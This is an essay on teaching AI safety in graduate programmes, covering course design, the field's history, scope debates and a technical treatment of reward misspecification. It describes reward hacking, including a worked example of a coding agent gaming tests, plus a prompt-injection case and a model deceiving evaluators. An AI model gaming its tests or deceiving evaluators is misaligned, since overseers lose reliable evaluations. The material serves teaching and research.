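# Teaching AI Safety at Graduate Level: Course Design, Content and the Obstacles in Engineering Programmes

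## AI safety as a university subject: basic ideas and kinds of course

AI safety is the study of how AI systems fail or cause harm, and of how to prevent this. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. Some use it only for the control of very capable future systems, while others include biased hiring software, unreliable robots and the regulation of AI companies. As a university subject, it is about ten years old. Berkeley taught a graduate course on "human-compatible AI" in spring 2016, a few other departments followed in 2018, and from about 2023 for-credit courses spread through North America, Europe and Japan. Most of these courses assume some knowledge of machine learning, so a newcomer needs a basic outline of it first.

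### How a model learns

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. In an ordinary program a programmer writes the rules. In a model nobody writes them: the behaviour comes out of the parameters, and training sets those. The developer feeds in an example, uses a formula (the loss) to measure how far the output lies from the right answer, computes for every parameter which small change would shrink the error, and makes all the changes at once. In symbols, one step is

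$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ for a small step size. Training repeats this step, gradient descent, an enormous number of times. The result often works very well, but nobody can open it and read off the rule it follows, which is a large part of why AI safety exists as a subject.

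A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is first trained to predict the next word in a stretch of text (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). Suppose the text runs "she put the kettle on the" and the next word is "stove". The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to "stove". The loss is 2.3 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.7 at $p = 0.5$, so gradient descent lowers the loss by raising $p$. After training on a huge body of text, the model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a useful assistant, because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question, as in an exam paper.

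For many tasks there is no right answer to copy. The developer then lets the system act and scores what happens. The score is the reward, and reinforcement learning is training that makes high-scoring actions more likely. A robot vacuum cleaner might get one point for every gram of dust it picks up. (It could also earn points by tipping the dust out and collecting it again, a small case of what researchers call reward misspecification.)

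Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the same idea to language models, with people as the source of the score. The model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. In the usual set-up the scores have to fit the formula

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

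so that equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means that raters should choose A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. What the model gets in the end is a reward for answers that a rater would probably like. Raters sometimes like a confident wrong answer.

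### Four terms

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded new university courses, adds that the system should do so reliably even once it is much more capable than its designers. *CS 690S* (2026), an alignment course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has a wider target, "human values and desires". Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, uses social media feeds to show how a system can do what its designers intend but conflict with what people value. Russell (2020) writes in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* that these feeds choose posts to maximise "engagement". A feed may do exactly what the company intended and still leave readers regretting the evening they spent on it. Russell also blames these feeds for pushing people towards extremes, which social scientists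 dispute, but the example does not depend on that claim.

*Interpretability* covers methods for finding out what a model computes internally. Suppose a phone's photo app labels pictures of a husky "wolf". Ordinary testing reveals the mistake. Researchers can then use an interpretability method to look for the cause inside the model, and might find that the label depends on snow in the background.

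An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A shop that plans to put a chatbot on its refunds page could write 500 refund questions with known answers and count the chatbot's errors. If the chatbot gets 490 right, the shop has an error rate of 2% for ordinary customers. *Red-teaming* is the search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. The shop could pay someone to spend a week trying to talk the chatbot into refunds it should refuse. A successful trick would show what a determined customer could get away with, but not how often anyone will try.

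### Forms of graduate course

Master's students typically spend one or two years mostly on courses, and many then leave for industry. Doctoral students spend several years mostly on research and take fewer courses, often chosen with a thesis topic in mind. The two groups regularly take the same classes, which makes it hard for instructors to set the level.

In a research seminar, a small group reads recent papers and the students do much of the presenting. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon course on robots and other systems that act in the physical world, students practise reviewing papers and writing project proposals. The course also admits advanced undergraduates. Princeton's COS 598A used "paper debates" in spring 2025, and one commenter on the forum LessWrong, Joie Zhang, found them good for deeper engagement.

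In a lecture course, the instructor organises the material and then tests whether students have learned it. CS120 at Stanford (2025) is a clear example, although it is numbered below graduate level. Students do required readings, take a weekly quiz and finish with a project. The autumn 2025 schedule covered reward functions and human preferences in the second week, red-teaming and interpretability in the middle weeks, and the supervision of advanced AI in the ninth. Guest lecturers came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

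The choice between seminars and lectures depends partly on the state of the literature. *About This Course*, the introduction to a graduate alignment course of winter 2024, sets out a compromise, with seminars on topics that published papers cover well, such as interpretability, and lectures on topics that nobody had yet organised for AI researchers. This seems sensible, because a student can prepare to present a conference paper in a week but can hardly be expected to reconstruct an argument scattered over years of blog posts.

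A laboratory course centres on experiments that students run themselves. In AI safety, this mostly means practical homework attached to lectures. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) pairs a two-hour lecture with a two-hour exercise class every week. *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), at the University of California, San Diego, includes hands-on homework and demonstrations of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Experiments on language models need computing power, which costs money. According to the course page, the practical work was possible partly because the company Thinking Machines gave students access to its tool Tinker.

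Some courses use more compact or unusual formats. Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) held its lectures and tutorials over five days in October. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) runs in Toronto from September to December as a shared graduate course, which up to 60 students from the institute's sponsoring and affiliate universities can attend free.

Safety courses have mostly been electives, which students choose, rather than required courses, which every student in a degree must pass. Because these students already wanted to take the course, an instructor can learn little from their enthusiasm about how a whole year group would respond to the same material.

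Courses vary widely in the preparation they expect. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) requires proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, as well as basic machine learning. UMass' *COMPSCI 684 Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026) assumes earlier classes in machine learning, language processing and security. *Trustworthy AI* (2026) admits graduate students from any part of its university and sets four large projects that a lawyer or a social scientist could approach as well as a programmer. Other courses teach some of the background themselves. Stanford's CS120 includes an optional machine-learning recap in its first week, and *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a course at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo that begins with machine-learning foundations and works up to alignment.

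### How the subject reached universities

Much of the early work happened outside degree programmes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and much of the discussion that followed took place in online communities and research centres, as *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* recounts.

At Berkeley, Russell and Anca Dragan taught Human-Compatible AI (CS 294-125) in spring 2016, the year CHAI opened. In autumn 2018, Andrew Critch and Russell taught Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence (CS 294-149), which people more often cite as a model. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) Open Philanthropy later listed it among courses it had not funded but would have been excited to fund. In spring 2020 Russell taught a third course, with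 two philosophers and an economist, on how to make decisions on behalf of many people. By Russell's account, these classes drew several students into the field, including Jaime Fisac, who attended in 2016 and later became a professor at Princeton. That account comes from a report on CHAI's own achievements, and students who choose such a course are likely to be interested in the field already.

By 2018, other universities besides Berkeley were teaching AI safety. Stanford's *CS 521* (2018), a spring seminar with a weekly speaker, gave credit to students who attended six of eight talks. Columbia's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy*, from the same period, was much broader, covering autonomous weapons and whether AI agents might one day deserve rights. Its set texts included both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*.

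Most people who wanted to learn the subject were not at Berkeley, Stanford or Columbia, and relied on reading lists. *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016) was a guide to technical work written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but as late as 2020 the standard advice to newcomers was still to read through an online forum and talk to researchers. As a result, new members of a reading group in Cambridge, England, could not follow the papers and left, while the regulars kept explaining the same ideas. Dewi Erwan and Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, put together an introductory curriculum for newcomers. The course moved online because of the pandemic, and 230 people from around the world applied for the second round.

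This became AI Safety Fundamentals. By late 2021 a round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Groups of four to six people met for an hour and a half each week to discuss set readings. The seven weeks of readings began with AGI and misaligned goals, moved on to learning from human feedback, and ended with interpretability and AI governance. Participants presented their own projects several weeks later. The organisers wrote very little of the material themselves. An earlier project, RAISE, had tried to produce its own and failed, and its founder later said that using existing papers and posts would have been far easier. The organisers put completion at 75 to 80%, compared with about 20% for typical open online courses.

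BlueDot Impact, which grew out of the Cambridge groups, says it has trained more than 10,000 people, including those on its governance and biosecurity courses (*About us*). It trained 400 in its first AI safety course in 2022. Student societies run similar programmes. MAIA, a student group at MIT, runs an eight-week course with no work outside the meetings (*AI Safety Fundamentals*, 2026).

Short courses such as AI Safety Fundamentals do not replace a degree course. AI Safety Fundamentals took about 40 hours over eight weeks, and its organisers said they could not teach machine learning itself in that time. Tübingen's course carries 6 credit points, or 150 to 180 hours at the European convention of 25 to 30 hours a point. BlueDot Impact offers applicants to its *Technical AI Safety* course a two-hour introduction to AI as sufficient background, while the prerequisites for Harvard's course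 would take an undergraduate years to complete.

The outside curricula did reach universities, though. CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris, has taught what it says were France's first accredited courses on the subject, at the École normale supérieure and in the MVA master's programme. It developed its teaching material into a textbook, now called the AI Safety Atlas, which has since been used in a course in Vancouver. Companies also contribute. *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* (Vika and Shah, 2025) announced free material from Google DeepMind for students and researchers.

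The number of credit courses has grown since 2023. Elad Hazan's page *Teaching* lists an advanced seminar at Princeton, AI Safety & Alignment, in autumn 2023. The winter 2024 alignment course followed, and its instructor thanked the students for trying out the course. The Shibaura course also dates from 2024, and Harvard, San Diego and Oxford all taught the subject in autumn 2025. In 2026 UMass alone has offered two courses. One was renumbered from CS 690F to COMPSCI 684, which looks like a regular course number, so the department probably means to keep it. Such a list favours universities that publish syllabi in English, so it is poor evidence of how common these courses are worldwide.

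### Three questions for a department

A department that wants its own course has to decide what to teach, and existing practice does not settle the question. Stanford's list of safety courses includes State Estimation and Filtering, a standard subject for control engineers, and a course on law and policy, neither of which would fit easily in an alignment seminar. The material also becomes outdated quickly. By April 2024, the 2016 reading list carried a notice directing readers to other sources.

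Teaching AI safety also means dividing a few dozen hours between theory, experiments and engineering practice for students who may have no common background, and finding a way to grade their work.

A new safety course will often have to find room in a timetable that includes very little AI. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) looked at computer science departments and found 73 universities with an AI major and 614 with no AI-specific programme of any kind. It also cites a 2024 master's thesis that sampled eighty research-heavy American universities, where the most common number of AI courses was three. Majors are undergraduate degrees, so these figures are only an indirect guide to graduate teaching.

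## What counts as AI safety in a syllabus

A student can learn little about a course's content from the title "AI safety". *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) gives two definitions. It first quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who limits AI safety to technical solutions that keep AI systems safe and reliable, and then describes a broader field that also includes misuse, machine ethics and policy. Liability law would be off-topic under Toner's definition but might take up a week of a course based on the broader one.

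Much of the disagreement concerns five neighbouring subjects, which all deal with harm from AI and have courses of their own.

### The neighbouring subjects

A typical lecture on AI safety itself covers how a system could earn a reward like the robot vacuum cleaner's without doing the job, and what would prevent that.

AI ethics is about which values a system should serve and who gains or loses when people use it. Tan and colleagues distinguish it from AI safety in much the same way. They describe safety teaching as training students to recognise common failures, plan simple tests and propose fixes, while ethics covers values, norms and effects on society. Their example of an ethics-centred course is "AI and Social Justice" at the University of Tokyo, where students discuss cases from hiring, policing and health care.

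Trustworthy machine learning is about what people should demand of a model besides accuracy. RPI's *CSCI 6962/4180 Trustworthy Machine Learning, Fall 2025* (2025) lists alignment, fairness, robustness, privacy and "attack surfaces", the points where an attacker could get in. Safety is often just one item on such a list. Notes on Jeannette Wing's lecture *Trustworthy AI* include it among six properties of a trustworthy computer system, along with reliability, security, privacy, availability and usability. A typical lecture might cover differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the finished model reveals almost nothing about any one person's record.

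Computer security is concerned with what an opponent could steal, break or take over. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as resilience against intentional attack. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public formula, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether noise has changed the message. An attacker could alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so to guard against attack the sender has to compute the number from both the message and a secret key.

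Stanford University's *AI security*, a lecture from a general computer security course, applies this way of thinking to AI. One slide has a photograph that a classifier labels "tabby cat" with 90% confidence. After an attacker adds faint noise, the classifier is 100% confident that it shows guacamole. (Several languages have a single word for safety and security. A slide from the University of Edinburgh's *Security, Privacy & Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists German *Sicherheit* and Welsh *diogelwch*, among others, so the distinction may need more explanation in an international class.)

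System safety engineering developed around aircraft and other dangerous machinery. Its engineers examine the whole installation, including operators and procedures, to identify which hazards remain and which controls limit them. A typical lecture teaches the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews the literature on how to build such cases from claims, arguments and evidence. For a warehouse robot, the claim might be that it will not injure a worker. The argument would be that it stops whenever a person comes within two metres, and the evidence would be a record of several thousand test approaches.

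AI governance is about who may build or use a system, under what rules, and who is responsible for any harm. A typical lecture might cover whether the developer or the hospital should pay when a diagnostic model harms a patient. Stanford University lists a course on the subject under law, computer science, communication and political science. Governance courses can also contain a good deal of alignment. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher and colleagues, 2025) groups AI failures by whether the flaw lies in data, goals, generalisation, human use or oversight. Flawed goals and flawed generalisation are standard topics in alignment seminars.

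### Four hard cases

Suppose an employer trains a model on ten years of its own hiring decisions, and the model rejects good applicants from one group because past managers did. Lin and colleagues would probably call this a safety failure, since they describe a medical AI with built-in bias as unsafe even when its data are secure. Elad Hazan left fairness out of *AI Safety & Alignment* (COS 597Q), his autumn 2023 seminar at Princeton University, because other Princeton courses covered it. Lydia Liu's course, for example, uses case studies from employment.

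The hiring model raises both a safety problem and an ethical one. The employer wanted good employees but trained the model to imitate past managers, and a safety class can analyse that like any other bad proxy. A better proxy would still not settle what fair treatment means. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified, and 30 of 100 from another. A perfect model, which picks exactly the qualified people, selects 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. To select equal shares of both groups, it would have to reject some qualified people or accept some unqualified ones. Whether the employer should want equal shares is a question for ethics and law.

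A chatbot that invents a court case for a lawyer is easier to classify. In the notes on Wing's lecture, reliability means doing the right thing and safety means doing no harm. The invented case is immediately a reliability failure. It becomes a safety failure if the lawyer files it and the client is harmed, which depends largely on how the firm checks its work. In Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), Peter Henderson included a study of AI legal research tools in a class on the wider context of deployment, alongside papers on military decisions and child-abuse hotlines.

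In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that a model will read. An email assistant might open a message containing the line "forward the last ten invoices to this address" and forward them. Lin and colleagues class this as a security problem. But the attack works because the model cannot reliably separate its user's instructions from text it is only supposed to process, and this weakness comes from how the developer built and trained it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model is easier to manipulate when badly set safety objectives make it too trusting.

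*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) separates safety from security by what each tries to protect. Safety work deals with the harm from a failure, and security work protects particular parts or properties of the system. On this view, a hidden instruction that makes the email assistant reply in rhyme is a security breach with hardly any safety consequence. An instructor could teach the attack in either course, although the security class would probably spend more time on the attacker and the safety class more on the model's training.

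The hardest case to classify is a model that deceives its evaluators, for example by behaving well whenever it detects a test and differently afterwards. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, this is a safety problem because no outsider is attacking. They add that the "adversary" in safety is often just complexity or uncertainty, but here a tester has to plan for something much more like a human opponent. Some security lecturers already list attacks by AI systems as a class of threat. Weuts and colleagues put agents that exploit oversight under governance, while MAIA, the MIT student group, covers deception under inner alignment, the problem of whether a model has learned the goal it was trained on.

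A safety course should probably include this case even if it leaves out others, because deception undermines the other tests that students learn to run. If the refunds chatbot could recognise the 500 test questions, its 2% error rate would be weak evidence of how it performs with real customers.

### What published syllabi include

Syllabi differ in their topics and in where they place safety among other concerns. Stanford University (2025) describes CS120 as mainly about current solutions and their limits, with some attention to future risks. In *CSDS 447*, a Case Western course on responsible AI engineering, safety is one of four properties that students learn to test and improve, along with fairness, robustness and explainability. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), the Center for AI Safety's textbook, covers a range of topics that extends to international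 treaties. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* is much narrower, covering only how to make an AI that is much smarter than humans act as its operator intends.

| Course or book | Main subjects | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS120 | Human preferences, data, red-teaming, interpretability, formal methods, AI and mental health | Mostly present |
| Stanford MS&E338 | Reinforcement learning theory, reward hacking, learning rewards under uncertainty | Future |
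| Princeton COS 597Q | Alignment methods, red-teaming, economic effects, the mind-body problem | Present and future |
| Princeton COS 598A | Robustness, alignment, oversight, interpretability, control, evaluation, liability | Present and future |
| CMU 15-783, as Tan and colleagues describe it | Changes in data after training, privacy, data poisoning, jailbreaking | Mostly present |
| Case Western CSDS 447 | Fairness, robustness, safety requirements, explainability | Mostly present |
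| Hendrycks | Machine learning, safety engineering, complex systems, collective action, governance | Present and future, on the scale of whole societies |

A course can draw on many disciplines yet cover a narrow range of risks, or the reverse, so ranking these courses from narrow to broad would be misleading. Hendrycks draws on engineering and economics but concentrates on large-scale risks, such as malicious use, rogue AI and races between developers. The Carnegie Mellon course stays within machine learning and deals with failures of systems already in use.

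The two Princeton seminars have the same title and almost the same description, but Hazan asked in 2023 what "existential and social risks" AI poses, and Henderson asked in 2025 about "safety risks". Henderson also dropped the mind-body problem from the description and added governance and "sociotechnical" safety, the study of AI together with the people and institutions around it. He spent two of his ten topic weeks on governance. A separate research series, *Princeton AI Alignment and Safety and Seminar*, puts privacy, copyright and misinformation under "safety" and human feedback under "alignment".

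Tan and colleagues made their own comparison before designing the Shibaura course. Their table rates six international and three Japanese entries for structured technical practice, such as red-teaming or replicating a published result. CS120, the Carnegie Mellon course and a student-led course at Berkeley got a "Yes", and BlueDot Impact got "Partial". COS 597Q and MIT's ethics courses got "Limited", as did all three Japanese entries, one of them with the qualification "varies".

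The researchers found a three-part pattern across the university courses. Students learn the basics of what current models can do and how they work, study safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and then do evaluation work, in which they design tests, analyse failures and propose remedies. The researchers call their scan illustrative, and it should be treated as no more than that. Only three of the nine entries are clearly open to graduate students at a university. The descriptions of COS 597Q are also inconsistent. According to the text, the course includes coding projects that replicate or extend safety papers, but the table lists only readings, presentations and a final talk. MS&E338 was not in the sample and does not fit the pattern well. It assumes students have taken a graduate course in machine learning, and they write opinion, review or research papers.

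### Broad or narrow

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue against treating AI safety as mainly a matter of existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. They searched two large databases, added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and narrowed nearly 2,800 candidates to 383 papers. They sorted these into eight types of risk, of which the most common was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data.

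One premise of their case is that present and future problems share methods. Work on adversarial robustness, for example, is relevant to both today's image classifiers and much more capable systems. But their search favoured finding such overlap. They looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which was bound to bring in a lot of ordinary robustness research, although they did drop papers that stated no need for safe AI. They also acknowledge leaving out online forums and most preprints, where much alignment work appears. The review is therefore good evidence that researchers do a lot of peer-reviewed work on everyday failures, but much weaker evidence that a student who can handle mislabelled photographs has learned how to test a deceptive model.

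They also expect a broad definition to win wider support. They argue that a focus on existential risk may shut out researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the predictions against safety measures in general. These effects are plausible, but counting papers cannot show how people react to a course title. A department could easily check by comparing enrolment under two descriptions of the same course.

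Supporters of a broad course can add that biased or unreliable systems are harming people now, and that graduates will soon be building more such systems. Hazan's reason for leaving out fairness is a good reply only if other courses cover present harms, which is unlikely at a university with few AI courses.

The case for a narrow course starts from how severe the harm could be. Stanford's page for MS&E338 describes superintelligence as plausible within a couple of decades or less, and notes that some people rank the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Boaz Barak's invitation to his Harvard course, likewise begins from a "significant chance" of profound change within years or decades. Even a small probability can matter if the loss is large enough. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion deaths, for example, is an expected loss of a million lives. But nobody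 can measure the probability, and at 1 in a million the expected loss falls to a thousand. The Stanford page also mentions people who think the concerns are overhyped, and a course can teach that dispute without settling it.

Defenders of a narrow scope also say that severe risks are neglected, and *AI Safety for Everyone* partly supports this claim. The least common of its eight categories was "undesirable behaviour", which includes research on whether a system will let people correct it. This must be partly because the paper left out the forums, and its search ended in November 2023, so the results cannot show how neglected the subject is today.

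Depth is the premise that matters most for a timetable. Because MS&E338 excludes so much, its notes can build from the foundations of reinforcement learning to a formal account of reward hacking and then to methods for learning rewards. But a term spent entirely on prompt injection could be just as deep, so depth is a reason to choose few topics, not a way to decide which ones. Formal depth can also take students far from real systems. *About This Course* says that the idealised planners in the first half of the course will differ from future AI in crucial ways, but that they are worth studying because students can change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds.

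The choice therefore depends a good deal on what else the university teaches. At Princeton or Stanford, a student who takes a narrow seminar can learn about bias or liability in another course. In a department with two or three AI courses, the same seminar could leave graduates who have never tested a working system for bias, so a broad course is probably better there. In either case, the instructor could follow the example of the MS&E338 page, which lists six excluded topics, including misuse, bias and governance, so that students can see what to look for elsewhere.

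## Teaching reward misspecification

Reward misspecification fits both broad and narrow courses. It already causes problems in ordinary software, and many arguments about much more capable AI depend on it. It also suits graduate students, because the theory is short and they can reproduce the basic effect on a laptop.

### Policies, returns and proxies

The theory describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action. For a cleaning robot, the state might be its position and a list of dirty rooms. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model is also a policy, because it takes the text so far as the state and gives a probability for every possible next token.

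A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The expected return of a policy is the average total reward it collects:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 received two steps from now counts as 8.1.

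The *true reward* measures what the designer wants. Usually nobody can write it down, so the developer trains the system on a *proxy reward*, a score that a computer can calculate. The proxy is misspecified if it differs from the true reward in a way that lets bad behaviour score highly. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward. A misspecified reward may never lead to hacking, for example if the system never finds a way to exploit it.

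The main theorem needs the return in a slightly different form. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Then

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

so the return is linear in these visit counts.

### When a proxy is hackable

The standard formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

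$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If $R_1$ is the proxy, changing from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the score but makes the real outcome worse. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight possible plans. A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one plan to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true value to the owner. If each room is worth 1, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally is unhackable if the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen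 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the kitchen is worth more than cleaning the other two rooms (2.5) but scores lower.

All this assumes that the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can also act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable, although it was unhackable over the eight fixed plans. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. Switching from the first plan to the second therefore raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

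According to the main theorem, this is bound to happen. A reward function is *trivial* if every policy gets the same return, and two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. If a set of policies contains an open set (roughly, a policy together with every policy whose probabilities differ from it only slightly), any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on the set are also equivalent on it. An unhackable proxy must therefore either be trivial, which makes it useless, or rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

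The main idea of the proof is short enough to present on a blackboard. In an open set, the visit counts can change a little in any direction, and because returns are linear in these counts, each reward function has one direction in which its return rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. If one hiker wants to go north and another north-east, a step to the west-north-west takes the first forward and the second back. The same argument applies to policies that already score close to the best on the proxy, because they also contain an open set.

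Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that their statement omits a condition, namely that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every non-trivial reward function ranks the policies in order along the line, in one direction or the other, so any two reward functions either agree completely or conflict. Students who enjoy proofs could look for the gap themselves.

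The theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training would ever move a system from the better one to the worse one, so it does not show that any system will hack its reward. The definition also counts cases that hardly matter in practice, such as superb behaviour with a low proxy score. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that is learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Their claim that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" goes further than the theorem, although they concede that their strict definition weakens this conclusion.

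The theorem also does not measure how much harm a hackable proxy does. Suppose the robot's proxy gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.999 for the kitchen. This proxy is hackable too, but a robot that maximises it will still clean the whole house.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition that is closer to what an engineer would worry about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning, but the policy with the highest proxy return has a lower true return than the reference policy. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) recommends the remedy this definition suggests, which is pursuing the proxy while staying close to the reference behaviour.

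Some small errors do more harm than setting the kitchen's reward too low. In *Reward Learning*, lecture notes for a Stanford course on Markov decision processes, Van Roy (2025) describes an agent that spends most of its time in an ordinary state with reward 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state, with reward −1, and then a goal with a large reward, after which it starts again. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and a full round takes 100 steps on average. The agent then averages (100 − 1)/100 = 0.99 per step. If the designer sets the intermediate state's reward to 5, because reaching it is a sign of progress, the agent can collect 5 per step by staying there, compared with 1.05 for continuing to the goal each round. Its true return then falls to −1 per step, the lowest possible.

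Van Roy finds the same mistake in an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. People compared short clips of play, and the researchers fitted a reward function to their choices. A player has to climb a ladder to fetch a key, but the trained agent climbed to the top and stayed there. People had presumably preferred clips in which the player was heading towards the key, but the fitting method treated each preference as a judgement of what happened within the clip.

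### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A coding agent writes a program, and automatic tests give it a score. Each attempt turns out in one of three ways:

- With probability 0.30 the program is honest and correct. It scores 0.9, because one test is too strict, and its true value is 1.
- With probability 0.05 the program games the tests, perhaps by storing the expected answers. It scores 1.0 and its true value is 0.
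- With probability 0.65 the program fails, and both numbers are 0.

The developer lets the agent make $n$ attempts and keeps the one with the best score, which is called best-of-$n$ sampling. The developer keeps an honest program if no attempt games the tests and at least one attempt succeeds. The probability that no attempt games the tests is $0.95^n$, which includes the $0.65^n$ probability that every attempt fails. The probability of true success is therefore $0.95^n - 0.65^n$.

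| Attempts | True success | Mean test score | Chance that the kept program games the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Extra attempts make it less likely that everything fails, but they also give the agent more chances to produce a gamed program, which beats any number of honest ones. The first effect is much larger up to about 4 attempts, as the chance of total failure falls from 0.65 to 0.18. At 16 attempts that chance is already 0.001, so more attempts can hardly help, but they still add gamed programs. True success peaks at 0.66 with 6 attempts. From 24 attempts on, the developer would do better to take a single attempt.

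The test score rises throughout, so it does not reveal the problem. Checking the tests on single attempts would not help much either, because the correlation between score and true value is 0.87, which most engineers would find reassuring. The problem comes from how the highest-scoring programs are ranked. If a gamed program scored 0.85 instead of 1.0, the agent would cheat just as often, but true success would be $1 - 0.70^n$, or more than 0.99 at 16 attempts. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a similar two-point example, in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

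Students can connect the table to the definitions by noting that "keep the best of 4" and "keep the best of 16" form a hackable pair, since the second has a higher score but lower true success. They should also notice that best-of-$n$ leaves the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning would raise the probability of whatever scores well. The 0.05 would then grow, and a policy that fully maximised the score would game the tests every time.

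### Two studies from 2022

Two experiments from 2022 were the first to measure these effects systematically. Their models are small by today's standards, so an instructor should present the results as history, but both designs are still good teaching material.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit a faulty proxy reward more. They wrote nine such proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. The proxies were of three kinds. A *misweighting* proxy includes the right quantities but weights them wrongly. An *ontological* proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of journey time. A *scope* proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as highways but not side streets. The researchers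 trained agents on each proxy, scored them on the true reward, and varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of the five it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size, as the agent switched to a different strategy. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and its proxy was average speed. Small networks merged, but larger ones stopped on the ramp so that the cars on the main road never had to slow down. Stopping can raise the average speed even though the passengers in the stationary car never get to work. In an invented example, if merging slows all 21 cars to 90 km/h, the average is 90, but if one car stands still and the other 20 drive at 100, the average is about 95.

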